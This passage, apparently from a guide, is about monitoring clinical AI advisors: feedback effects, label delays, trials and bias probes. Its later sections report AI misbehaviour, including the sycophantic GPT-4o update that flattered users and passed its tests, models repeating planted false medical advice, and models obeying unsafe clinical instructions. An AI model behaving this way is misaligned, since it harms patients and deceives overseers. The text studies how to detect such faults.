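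This adjustment would prevent an alarm when the only change is that the hospital admits more older patients. But patients would still be receiving more wrong decisions, and the advisor may be unsuitable for older patients, so the hospital should also keep an unadjusted chart.

### When treatment prevents the predicted event

The calculations so far rely on reviewers who judge a decision by what the clinician knew at the time. Many hospitals instead compare an advisor's predictions with what happened to the patients, which is cheaper but creates a feedback problem. Suppose an advisor warns that 100 patients are likely to develop septic shock, and 40 of them would develop it with standard care alone. If doctors respond by treating all 100 and prevent three-quarters of these cases, only 10 warnings prove correct instead of 40. The 30 warnings that led doctors to prevent septic shock count as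 false alarms.

As doctors respond better to the advisor's warnings, fewer of the patients it flags develop septic shock, so its measured accuracy falls. A hospital might then retire a useful advisor, or retrain it on the new records, in which patients with dangerous symptoms seem to do well. If staff instead start to ignore the warnings, more patients develop septic shock and the advisor appears to improve.

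*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) examines the obvious correction of scoring only the patients who received standard care. These patients are not typical, because doctors treat the patients with the highest predicted risk and those left over are mostly at low risk. The advisor's overall accuracy or AUROC among them can therefore change just because doctors treat more people.

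One could give more weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. Feng and colleagues advise against relying on this, because the hospital would have to know how likely each patient was to get treatment, and that changes as doctors come to trust or distrust the advisor. They propose comparing patients with the same predicted risk instead. Among untreated patients with a predicted risk of 20%, for example, the hospital checks whether the share who develop septic shock has changed. This works if either of two conditions holds:

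- Among patients with the same prediction and the same other recorded characteristics, the choice of who gets treatment is unrelated to who would have become ill without it.
- Doctors do use unrecorded information, such as how ill a patient looks, but the resulting bias stays the same over time.

The second condition is easier to satisfy. Suppose 20% of patients with a certain score would develop septic shock without treatment, but only 12% of the untreated ones do, because doctors treat the patients who look sickest. If the figure for untreated patients rises to 17% and the gap is still 8 points, the true risk has risen to 25%. The hospital has measured the 5-point rise correctly, although both of its figures were too low. But if doctors become better at spotting the sickest patients while the advisor's predictions get worse, the figure for untreated patients may not change. In a simulation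 where both changes happened at once, the chance of detecting the failure fell by 30%.

An institution that follows its advisor closely also loses much of the data it would need to check the advisor. In a second simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When the predictions had become worse mainly for high-risk patients, detection took much longer, because hardly any of those patients were left untreated. When the predictions had also become worse for low-risk patients, following them this closely made little difference to detection time.

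Feng and colleagues also tried their method on a model that predicts nausea after surgery, using the records of 2,434 patients in San Francisco. They started a CUSUM in December 2019 that estimated the model's normal performance as it ran. It raised an alarm in late 2020, and the chart suggested that the change had begun in May. The alarm alone could not show which of at least three possible causes was responsible: the department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the virus had affected patients' general health.

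A more direct solution is to give some clinicians or patients no advice and compare the results, if that is ethical.

### When a harmful model looks accurate

Feedback can also hide harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only patients with a good predicted outlook. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a poor outlook, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to it, so the centre has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited most.

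Some invented numbers show what happens to the accuracy score. Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind:

| | Alive at six months, everyone treated | Alive at six months, model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing tumour | 40 | 20 |
| **AUROC of the model** | **0.60** | **0.71** |

Twenty more patients have died, yet the model predicts survival more accurately than before. It predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would die sooner, and this became more accurate when those patients lost treatment. A team that monitored only accuracy would report an improvement.

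Whether a rising AUROC is good or bad depends on how doctors use the predictions and what they did before. For a simple case with one treatment and two kinds of patient, van Amsterdam and colleagues work out all the combinations:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
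| Patients with a good outlook | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

Few hospitals could use this table directly, since doctors normally treat some patients and not others. But it does show that an advisor with a high or rising score after deployment isn't necessarily safe.

A model is well calibrated if, for example, events it predicts with a probability of 20% happen 20% of the time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it, it has made no useful difference. Either doctors' treatment decisions have stayed the same, or they have changed only where treatment has no effect. Poor calibration after deployment may therefore be a sign that the advisor is helping.

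This need not contradict Feng and colleagues, who treat a loss of calibration as a reason for alarm, because the two groups measure different things. Van Amsterdam and colleagues compare predictions with what happened under whatever treatment patients received, while Feng and colleagues compare them with what would have happened under standard care. A useful sepsis advisor can stay calibrated to outcomes under standard care while being miscalibrated to the outcomes that actually occur. Before it plots anything, the hospital has to decide which of these outcomes its advisor is supposed to predict.

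### Wait for late labels

A chart can't raise an alarm before the labels arrive. Kore and colleagues note that outcomes may take days, weeks or months. If the example hospital labelled every decision but had to wait 90 days to learn each right answer, it would detect the failure after about 131 days instead of 41, and by then 180 extra decisions would have gone wrong instead of 56. Feng and colleagues assume that outcomes are known at once, so their method would also be slower in practice.

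Accuracy figures can also be misleading when some outcomes are recorded sooner than others. If a hospital records a death on the day it happens but counts a patient as a survivor only after 30 days, the latest month on its chart will contain deaths and no survivors. The hospital should therefore wait 30 days before scoring any case, even one whose outcome is already known.

Hospitals can track an earlier sign instead of waiting for the final outcome. Dolin and colleagues give the example of using readmission within 30 days in place of a 90-day outcome. The earlier sign may stop matching the final outcome, for instance if the hospital opens a clinic that prevents early readmissions, so someone still has to check a sample of cases once the final outcomes are known.

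A language model can label cases immediately, but its labels can drift even when the advisor hasn't changed. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* cites an audit of three commercial programs that write doctors' notes, in which a language model checked possible errors. Changing only that model's instruction raised the share of possible errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. On a CUSUM, such a change would look like a severe drop in the advisor's accuracy. The paper proposes another CUSUM to track how often clinicians disagree with the reviewing model on a sample of cases. A rise in disagreement could come from the reviewing model, the advisor or the patients, but the hospital would know that it could no longer trust the labels without checking them.

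### Keep a fixed baseline

Many monitoring systems compare recent cases with a reference period. If that period moves forward with time, the system can miss a slow decline in accuracy. Suppose the example hospital's error rate climbs evenly from 4.0% to 4.5% over two years, and the hospital labels all 25,000 decisions in each quarter. Errors rise by about 16 per quarter, but the difference between two quarters has a standard deviation of about 44, so comparing each quarter with the previous one will probably never reveal the decline. The last quarter has about 1,120 errors, 120 more than expected at the original rate. That excess is nearly four times the standard deviation of a single quarter's count, which is about 31.

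A model's accuracy can decline slowly. Guan and colleagues describe a study of 1.83 million hospital records from Maryland in which models that predicted deaths remained useful for more than a year but gradually got worse.

A fixed baseline eventually becomes out of date, because hospitals open new wards and adopt better treatments. The hospital should then set a new one, but only after an audit has shown that decisions are still as good as before, and it should keep the old one on the chart. Retraining the advisor needs similar care. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, retraining often repaired a small fault before the CUSUM could detect it. But they had to use separate cases for retraining and monitoring, because a model's results on cases used to train it are a poor test of its accuracy.

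### Limit the false alarms

The people who watch these charts can get alert fatigue too. Suppose the hospital tests 50 characteristics of its incoming patients every week, from age to blood pressure, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each test. It will average two or three false alarms a week, or about 130 a year, even if nothing changes. Within a few months the team may start closing alarms without investigating them.

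A limit of 0.1% for each test reduces the number of false alarms to two or three a year, but the tests will miss more real changes. Dolin and colleagues point to statistical methods that control the share of false alarms across many tests at once. These methods limit alarms caused by chance, but not alarms caused by real changes that do no harm, such as those in the experiment by Badea and colleagues. A drift alarm should therefore usually lead to a limited check, such as labelling 200 extra cases of the kind that changed, while an alarm from a CUSUM of wrong decisions should lead to a full investigation.

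*Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026) proposes a program that classifies drift by its cause, such as a new version of the diagnosis codes, so that staff see fewer harmless alarms. The paper also warns that a team may trust the classification too much and dismiss an alarm that deserved attention. The hospital can guard against this as it does with overrides, by investigating a random sample of the alarms that the program or the team dismissed.

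## Compare results with and without the advisor

An advisor can be accurate and still change nothing, because clinicians may ignore it or have already reached the same answer. Results can also improve or worsen for unrelated reasons, such as new staff or a bad flu season. To learn how the advisor affects decisions and patients, a hospital has to compare similar patients over the same period, some whose clinicians get the advice and some whose clinicians don't.

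Alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, show how much the comparison group matters. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* compares patients before and after the introduction of an alert and a set of recommended care steps. Deaths within 30 days fell from 36.7% to 30.5%. The alert may have saved lives, but other changes over the same period could also explain the drop. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* lists ten non-randomised studies of kidney alerts, seven of which reported better patient outcomes. Three randomised trials found less benefit, and possible harm in some groups. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, which pools the evidence, concludes that the alerts are unlikely to cut deaths by 10% and links them to more dialysis.

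Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. It also solves the feedback problem, because the patients treated without advice show what would have happened to the others without it.

### Run the advisor silently first

Before launch, a hospital can run the advisor in shadow mode, with its advice hidden. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes a five-week trial of this at Stanford with twelve models that predict whether a laboratory test will come back abnormal. All twelve ranked patients less accurately than they had on old records. The AUROC for sodium tests, for example, fell from 0.79 to 0.71. The patients may have changed, or the models may have lacked data that appear in the old records but reach the live system too late.

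Silent running can't show whether the advice helps, since nobody acts on it. A five-week run in winter also provides little evidence about the summer. But silent running is an efficient way to test an update, because the old and new versions can advise on the same cases. Suppose an update raises the share of wrong advice in the example hospital from 10% to 12.8%. On 5.4% of cases only the new version is wrong, and on 2.6% only the old one is. The hospital would need about 630 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the rise, and reviewers would have to judge only the 50 or so on which one version is right and the other wrong. If each version advised on separate patients, reviewers would have to judge about 1,600 cases per version for the same chance.

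### Decide who gets the advice

To measure the effect on final decisions, the hospital has to show the advice to some people and not to others. It can do this in several ways:

| Design | When it is possible | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce the advisor ward by ward, in random order | Before everyone has the advisor or the update | Other changes during the same months; too few wards |
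| Hide the advice for random patients | The software can hide it case by case | Clinicians learn from the advice and apply it to everyone |
| Hide the advice from random clinicians | Clinicians mostly treat their own patients | Clinicians talk to each other and share patients; some are better than others |
| Alternate periods with and without the advice | The advisor is easy to switch off and results come quickly | Clinicians remember the advice; seasons change; too few periods |
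| Run the old and new versions side by side | The old version still works | Both versions may have the same fault |

Staff may accept a staggered introduction more easily because every ward eventually gets the advisor. *Care Bundle for Acute Kidney Injury in Cardiac Patients* mentions a staggered trial of a kidney programme that improved recognition of acute kidney injury and shortened hospital stays but did not reduce deaths within 30 days. More wards have the advisor in the later months of such a trial, so the analysis has to compare wards within the same month. Otherwise, any general improvement in care would look like an effect of the advisor.

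A hospital that alternates by season, with the advisor on in winter and off in summer, might measure only the effect of flu. A better design divides the year into pairs of weeks and uses a coin toss to decide which week of each pair has the advice. This design suits antibiotic choices better than cancer screening, where a patient's result may arrive many weeks later.

Some advisors show advice only when a patient's risk exceeds a threshold. Corbin and colleagues point out that a hospital can then compare patients just above the threshold with patients just below it. The hospital doesn't have to withhold any advice it would otherwise show, but the result applies only to patients near the threshold.

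A study with plenty of data can still be inconclusive if it has too few units. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (Austrian, 2021) describes tests at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group, of three wordings for a reminder to counsel smokers. The team randomly assigned whole practices. Before the test, one group of practices accepted 26% of reminders and the other two accepted 21%, which made simple comparisons misleading. The reminder appeared 26,975 times in the first round, but after adjustment for differences between practices, the odds ratio for a wording about extra income, compared with one about the institution's priorities, was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.67). The test could therefore have missed a large effect in either direction. The team also tracked safety measures, but its reported results for this test cover only how often clinicians acted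 on the reminder, so they can't show whether any wording harmed patients.

### A kidney alert in six hospitals

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the randomised trials of kidney alerts, covering 6,030 patients in six American hospitals. When a clinician opened the chart of a patient with acute kidney injury, the software randomly assigned the patient to have a pop-up alert shown or only recorded. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with pop-up alerts and 20.9% of those without had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe injury (relative risk 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13).

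This average hid a possible danger at the two non-teaching hospitals, where 59 patients with alerts died (15.6%), compared with 33 without alerts (8.6%). The researchers had planned to examine each hospital separately, but they grouped the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results, so chance may explain part of the difference. They also found no change in care that explained the deaths. The trial's safety board, which could have recommended stopping the trial, saw interim results only for all six hospitals combined. To catch such harm early, a hospital has to choose the groups before the trial starts and check each one as it proceeds.

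Each patient's alerts reached a median of seven clinicians, who could also treat patients without alerts. The researchers expected some clinicians to learn to spot the condition unaided, which would shrink the difference between the two groups, so they enrolled 20% more patients. They acknowledge that a larger sample makes a small difference easier to detect but does not correct for the shrinkage.

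### Two studies in Nairobi clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports another study at Penda Health, the network of clinics in and around Nairobi where the Kenyan studies described earlier took place. The study, by Penda and OpenAI, covered nearly 40,000 visits over 11 weeks. Within each of 15 clinics, Penda chose half of the clinicians at random to use AI Consult, a version of the tool that checks the record as the clinician types. It shows a green tick, a yellow bell or a red warning that the clinician must acknowledge. The tool also ran for the other clinicians, but they didn't see its output.

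Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. After a one-month introductory period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 6.9% to 24.2%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (6.8% to 18.3%) than those without it. The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%.

Clinicians also learned from the tool. Among those who could see its warnings, the share of visits in which the first check of at least one part of the record produced a red warning fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% among the others. If Penda had hidden the advice for random patients instead, the same clinicians would have treated both groups, and this learning would have narrowed the gap between them. One clinician reported "a ripple effect on non users of AI", so some of the learning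 may have spread to the other clinicians anyway.

The software alone does not explain the result. During the introductory period, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could have been chance. Penda then began coaching clinicians who left red warnings unresolved and showing them how they compared with their colleagues. Visits with the tool also took longer (a median of 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0). The physicians judged written records, and the tool encouraged longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Pairs of physicians agreed only modestly on what counted as an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

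The study could detect these changes because errors were common. If the error rate had been 4.0% in one group and 4.5% in the other, 5,666 ratings would have had only about a one in four chance of revealing the difference. The study was also poorly suited to detecting harm. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they did not feel better. The difference was not significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Patients' behaviour can also be misleading. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%, compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the drugs they wanted. Staff filed only 12 safety reports. Reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm, but so few reports can't rule out rare harm.

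The randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues had fewer patients than the 2025 study had visits, but followed nearly all of them for 14 days. It randomly assigned 103 clinicians and was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. As reported earlier, the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction probably changed because patients from some clinics were split unevenly between the groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others. The researchers estimate that the tool's true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients.

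The trial could therefore rule out a large rise in treatment failures but not a rise in rare harms. There were 14 deaths or hospital admissions in the AI group and 17 in the comparison group. Even if the AI group had had 25, the difference would have been hard to tell from chance. Simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. A configuration error also let some clinicians in the comparison group use the tool during 45 visits, so a hospital should check its logs to confirm who saw the advice.

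A larger trial can detect a difference in deaths if deaths are common enough. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial of 15,965 hospital patients in which an AI read heart traces and warned doctors about patients at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the AI group died, compared with 4.3% of the others.

### How many decisions the example hospital needs

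Suppose the example hospital runs two versions of its advisor side by side, and final decisions are wrong 4.0% of the time with one and 4.5% with the other. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% limit on false alarms, the number of labelled decisions in each group is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

n = 6.19 × (0.0384 + 0.0430) / 0.005² ≈ 20,000.

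The two groups together need about 40,000 decisions, which is all the hospital's decisions over nearly five months. Reviewing each decision twice, at ten minutes per review, would take more than 13,000 hours, so the comparison is realistic only if records or a tested reviewing model supply most of the labels. *AI Monitoring*, a blog post from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, warns that most health systems lack the staff and money to monitor AI comprehensively.

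This calculation assumes that the hospital assigns each decision separately. If it assigns clinicians, it needs more decisions, because one clinician's decisions resemble each other. The number grows by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of decisions per clinician and ρ measures how alike they are. Agweyu and colleagues planned for a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies a ρ of about 0.0056. With the same ρ, the example hospital would need about 73,000 decisions, or nearly nine months.

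Assigning whole departments could make the comparison impossible. A group of k departments never provides more information than k/ρ independent decisions, however many decisions it includes. If the hospital has 25 departments and ρ is only 0.001, the 12 departments in one group provide at most as much information as 12,000 independent decisions, well short of 20,000. The hospital could reduce this problem by measuring each department's error rate before the trial and comparing the changes.

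### A worse advisor can still beat none

An advisor that has got worse can still be better than no advisor. Suppose the example hospital's clinicians would be wrong in 6.0% of decisions without it. The advisor reduced that rate to 4.0% last year, preventing 2,000 wrong decisions, but reduces it only to 4.5% this year, preventing 1,500. A trial this year with about 2,700 labelled decisions in each group would probably confirm that the advisor still helps, and managers might take this as proof that nothing is wrong.

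To detect that the benefit has shrunk, the hospital would have to run a trial in both years and compare the results. Each trial would need about 48,000 labelled decisions made with advice and another 48,000 made without it. Together, the two trials would use nearly every decision the hospital makes in two years, half of them made without advice.

An unaided group can still help explain a rise in errors that another method found. If errors rise equally with and without the advisor, the likely cause is a change in the patients or the reviewers. If they rise only with the advisor, the cause is probably the advisor or the way staff use it.

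Comparing each update only with the version before it can also miss a gradual decline. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this decline "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. If the example hospital accepts any update that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the error rate, five updates could each pass and together raise the rate from 4.0% to 4.5%. A trial would need nearly half a million decisions in each group to detect a single increase of 0.1 points.

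Always comparing updates with the first version, or with no AI, is also a weak test, because an advisor that has improved could lose all its gains and still pass. In simulations, simple approval rules often let accuracy decline. The researchers propose testing each update against all previously approved versions, with a limit on the expected number of bad approvals. Their simulations assume the patients stay the same, but in a real hospital, an old version may be as out of date as the new one. The provider of a language model may also have withdrawn the old version.

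### The ethics of withholding advice

When nobody knows whether an advisor helps, a patient who goes without it loses nothing of proven value. NYU Langone Health uses this argument to defend its randomised tests of hospital procedures, and the kidney trial supports it. Ethics boards let the trial proceed without patients' consent, partly because the alert seemed unlikely to affect their welfare. If the alert did cause the extra deaths, the patients without it were safer, and a hospital that had used it for every patient might never have discovered the harm.

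The argument is weaker once an advisor has been shown to prevent errors. In the 2025 Penda study, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician in the comparison group. The tool was running silently and had produced several red warnings recommending closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them. Seeing them might not have saved the patient, but hiding such serious warnings is hard to justify. A hospital could show urgent warnings to all clinicians and randomise only advice whose value is in doubt.

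Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, argue for keeping a permanent group without advice, called a holdout set, though they admit that this "appears ethically tenuous". Their main example is a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, so that doctors can give aspirin to women at high risk. Because of the feedback problem, a score retrained on these women's records could underestimate the danger for future patients. A holdout set provides records that the score has not influenced, and only its members lose the benefit of the score.

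The holdout set must be large enough to train an accurate score but no larger than necessary. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the total harm to patients grows no faster than N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients. Eight times as many patients would mean at most about four times as much harm. This supports sharing one holdout set among many hospitals, as long as their patients are similar.

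If the example hospital alone withheld advice from a random 5% of decisions, clinicians would make about 100 extra wrong decisions a year in this group, and about 10 of them would harm a patient. If every decision in the group were labelled, the hospital could easily confirm each year that the advisor helps. But a fall in the benefit from 2.0 to 1.5 percentage points would be about as large as the standard error of the change. A permanent holdout would therefore be a poor way to detect this silent failure, and the hospital would do better to randomise for a limited time when it introduces an update.

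A randomised test is also no longer justified when the team already expects one version to be better. The NYU team first tested new wording for a flu vaccine alert on random patients and found almost no effect. It then redesigned the alert so that nurses could no longer dismiss it without giving a reason, and introduced this version for everyone because it no longer considered it an open question which version was better. The alert then appeared 8.4 times per patient per day, down from 23. A team hardly needs a comparison group to recognise a drop that large, but it does need one to detect a change of half a percentage point in wrong decisions.

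### When no unaided group is left

After several years, a hospital may have no clinicians who still work as they did before the advisor. If the hospital then hides the advice from some clinicians, it will learn how well current staff perform without it. Clinicians who have lost skill will do worse than they once did, which makes the advisor look more useful. The advisor will look less useful if clinicians have learned from it, as the Penda clinicians did, because they will do better without it than they once did. Some may also consult a public chatbot instead, so the hospital would unknowingly be comparing two AI advisors.

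Hospitals that have never used the advisor could be used for comparison, but their patients and staff differ, and there will be fewer of them as such tools spread. Before launch, a hospital should therefore save a random sample of a few thousand unaided decisions, with the records as they stood at the time. Years later, it can mix these decisions into an audit to check whether its reviewers have become stricter. The sample can't show how unaided clinicians would treat later patients with newer drugs, and no later study can fully recover this.

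## Look for small, systematic bias in the advice

A trial that compares average results can miss a fault that affects only a few kinds of patient. Subtle misalignment is often such a fault, because it may bias the advice only in certain circumstances. To look for this bias, a hospital can change a detail that should not affect the advice, such as the patient's insurer, and check whether the advice changes.

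### Known and possible kinds of bias

The best-known bias in language models is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In a hospital, a doctor might write that a headache is probably a migraine and ask whether the patient needs a scan. A sycophantic advisor would tend to find reasons not to scan. Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, describes a study by Chen and colleagues that links sycophancy in language models to false medical information.

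Models can also repeat false information that is already in the record. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers took real discharge summaries and inserted one invented recommendation into each. One recommendation advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk. The researchers sent more than a million prompts to nine models, which often repeated the false advice. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports the same problem with false claims in social media discussions about health.

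These invented examples illustrate other possible leans. An advisor supplied by an insurer might suggest physiotherapy before a scan slightly more often than doctors would. One from a company that also sells a laboratory test might recommend that test too often. An advisor might send too many people with mild chest pain to the emergency department because its maker is more likely to be blamed for a missed heart attack than for an unnecessary visit. Such leans can arise without anyone intending them. For example, a model trained on old records could learn to recommend less treatment for patients whose insurers used to refuse to cover it.

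### How a lean differs from an ordinary error

Ordinary errors occur in all directions and often look wrong to an expert. Systematic bias depends on context, so the same advisor may give excellent advice to a doctor who asks an open question and poor advice to one who has already stated a plan. Each biased answer can also be defensible on its own. Many headaches don't need a scan, so when an advisor agrees with a doctor's plan to skip one, a reviewer who sees only that case can't tell whether the advisor weighed the evidence or just deferred to the doctor.

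Every institution that uses the model may have the same bias. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, all with a single default personality. If 50 hospitals like the example hospital used an advisor with the same fault, they would together make 25,000 extra wrong decisions a year. A hospital that compared its prescribing with the other 49 would look normal. Language models used as reviewers may also share the bias and approve the advice.

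A small bias in advice can matter when many people receive that advice. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) cites research in which minor differences in how social media platforms selected information had significant effects on public opinion.

### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

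Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on prepared questions, and the results generally looked good. It then gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the good results and released the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's hidden instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

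The user test was a poor way to find this fault. People who are told they are right often rate the answer highly, so a more sycophantic model could score better. A hospital that judged its advisor by its doctors' satisfaction would have the same problem.

OpenAI caught the fault within days, but the change was large and hundreds of millions of people were using the product. A hospital with 500 clinicians might take far longer to notice a weaker fault. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it did not announce it proactively. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates, to test for sycophancy, and to block releases over behavioural problems even when the metrics are good.

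### Change one fact and compare the answers

A hospital can test for a lean with paired probe cases. The two cases in a pair are identical except for one fact that should not change the advice:

| Possible lean | First version | Second version | Advice to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user | The doctor asks what to do | The doctor adds that she plans to send the patient home | Whether to admit the patient |
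| Favouring the payer | The patient has insurer A | The patient has insurer B, which covers the same care | Whether to order a scan |
| Favouring the vendor | The vendor's own test is one of two equivalent tests | A competitor's test takes its place | Whether to order that test |
| Protecting the provider | The notes do not mention a complaint | The patient once complained about a parking fee | Whether to refer to a specialist |

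The hospital should give the advisor each version in a new session so that the first answer cannot affect the second. The hospital can detect a change in the advice without deciding which answer was right, but it needs a reference standard to learn whether the change would harm patients.

The hard part is choosing a fact that should not affect the advice. A patient's insurer may matter if it won't pay for a drug that the patient can't afford. A doctor's opinion is also evidence, because she has examined the patient and the advisor has not. One solution is to include her opinion in both versions of the case, so that she plans to send the patient home in one and to admit the same patient in the other. A good advisor might give her view some weight, but if it firmly endorses both plans, it is probably just agreeing with her. A panel of clinicians should decide which facts ought to matter before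 anyone sees the advisor's answers.

The hospital also has to measure how much the model's answers to the same case vary. *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* describes a study that gave models the same patient descriptions again after 24 hours, and also in French. If a tenth of answers change when the wording stays the same, a similar share of changes in French is no evidence that language affects the answers.

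### Two hundred pairs in the example hospital

Suppose an update makes the example hospital's advisor more likely to agree with a doctor who has already stated a plan. This matters only in the 2% of decisions where the doctor states a plan and the evidence is mixed. In those 2,000 decisions a year, the share of wrong final decisions rises by 25 percentage points, from 4% to 29%, because doctors seldom reject advice that agrees with them. Across the whole hospital, the error rate rises by

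0.02 × 25 = 0.5 percentage points,

from 4.0% to 4.5%.

A random audit of 200 decisions would include about four of the affected kind, and the update would add about one error. An audit of 9,900 decisions, large enough to have a good chance of detecting the overall rise, would include 198 of them, with about 57 errors among them instead of 8. But the reviewers would find that pattern only if they sorted the cases by what the doctor had told the advisor.

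Now suppose the hospital writes 200 pairs in which the evidence is mixed, and the doctor states a plan in only one version of each. Every pair tests the lean, so about 200 × 0.25 = 50 answers will change, all towards the doctor's plan. If b answers change in the suspected direction and c change in the opposite direction, the hospital can calculate

z = (b − c) / √(b + c),

which measures the imbalance in standard deviations. With b = 50 and c = 0, z is 7.1. If the model's ordinary variation adds 10 changes in each direction, b is 60, c is 10 and z is still 6.0. Chance would almost never produce such a result.

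Writing 200 pairs might take clinicians 100 hours, at half an hour each, compared with 3,300 hours of reviewing for the large audit. Rerunning the pairs takes almost no staff time, so the hospital could find the bias on the day of the update.

The calculation is favourable because it assumes all 200 pairs test the right lean. A hospital that spread them over ten possible leans would have 20 pairs for each, and would see about five changed answers for the lean the advisor actually had. If the advisor had no lean, five changes would all fall in the suspected direction by chance about 3% of the time. With ten leans to test, such a result would be a reason to write more pairs about that lean, but not proof that it exists.

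The pairs also don't show how much the lean matters in practice. The 50 changed answers show how strongly the advisor responds when a doctor states a plan, but the hospital has to check its logs to find out how often doctors state one. If a lean of 25 points affected only 0.02% of decisions, it would add five wrong decisions a year instead of 500.

### Unsafe orders and short reminders

*Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach on a much larger scale to test 20 language models. In each case, the model was asked to do something unsafe, such as skip a patient's consent or prescribe opioids without an assessment. It then chose among four actions, two harmful and two safe. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that there were 601 cases. Of these, 501 were variants of 50 invented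 templates. The other 100 came from real discharge recommendations, to which the researchers added a contradictory request, such as leaving out follow-up blood tests to reduce workload.

The researchers then changed only the surrounding words. Some versions were neutral, while others applied one of six kinds of pressure, such as an order from a superior, a claim that colleagues had already complied, or an assurance that somebody else was responsible. Some versions also included a short reminder to verify the request or refer it to someone more senior if it conflicted with policy or patient safety. Each model answered 84 versions of every case ten times, which produced about 10 million answers in total.

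| | Harmful choices without a reminder | Harmful choices with a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 16.6% | 10.1% |
| Invented cases | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| Cases from real discharge recommendations | 46.6% | 24.5% |

The reminder helped 19 of the 20 models, but they still made many harmful choices. The pressure had a smaller effect. Without a reminder, models chose a harmful action in 16.0% of cases when a superior gave the order and 14.3% when the wording was neutral, so most of the harmful choices would have occurred without any pressure. (The overall rate of 16.6% is higher than the preprint's rate for any single kind of wording, so Omar and colleagues must have averaged the two sets of figures differently.)

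A hospital would struggle to detect a difference as small as the one between 14.3% and 16.0%, which in 200 pairs would mean three or four more changes in one direction than in the other. If the model's answers changed in 5% of pairs overall, the hospital would need about 1,100 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Paired cases are good at revealing a strong bias in a particular situation, but detecting a weak bias that affects every case takes many more pairs.

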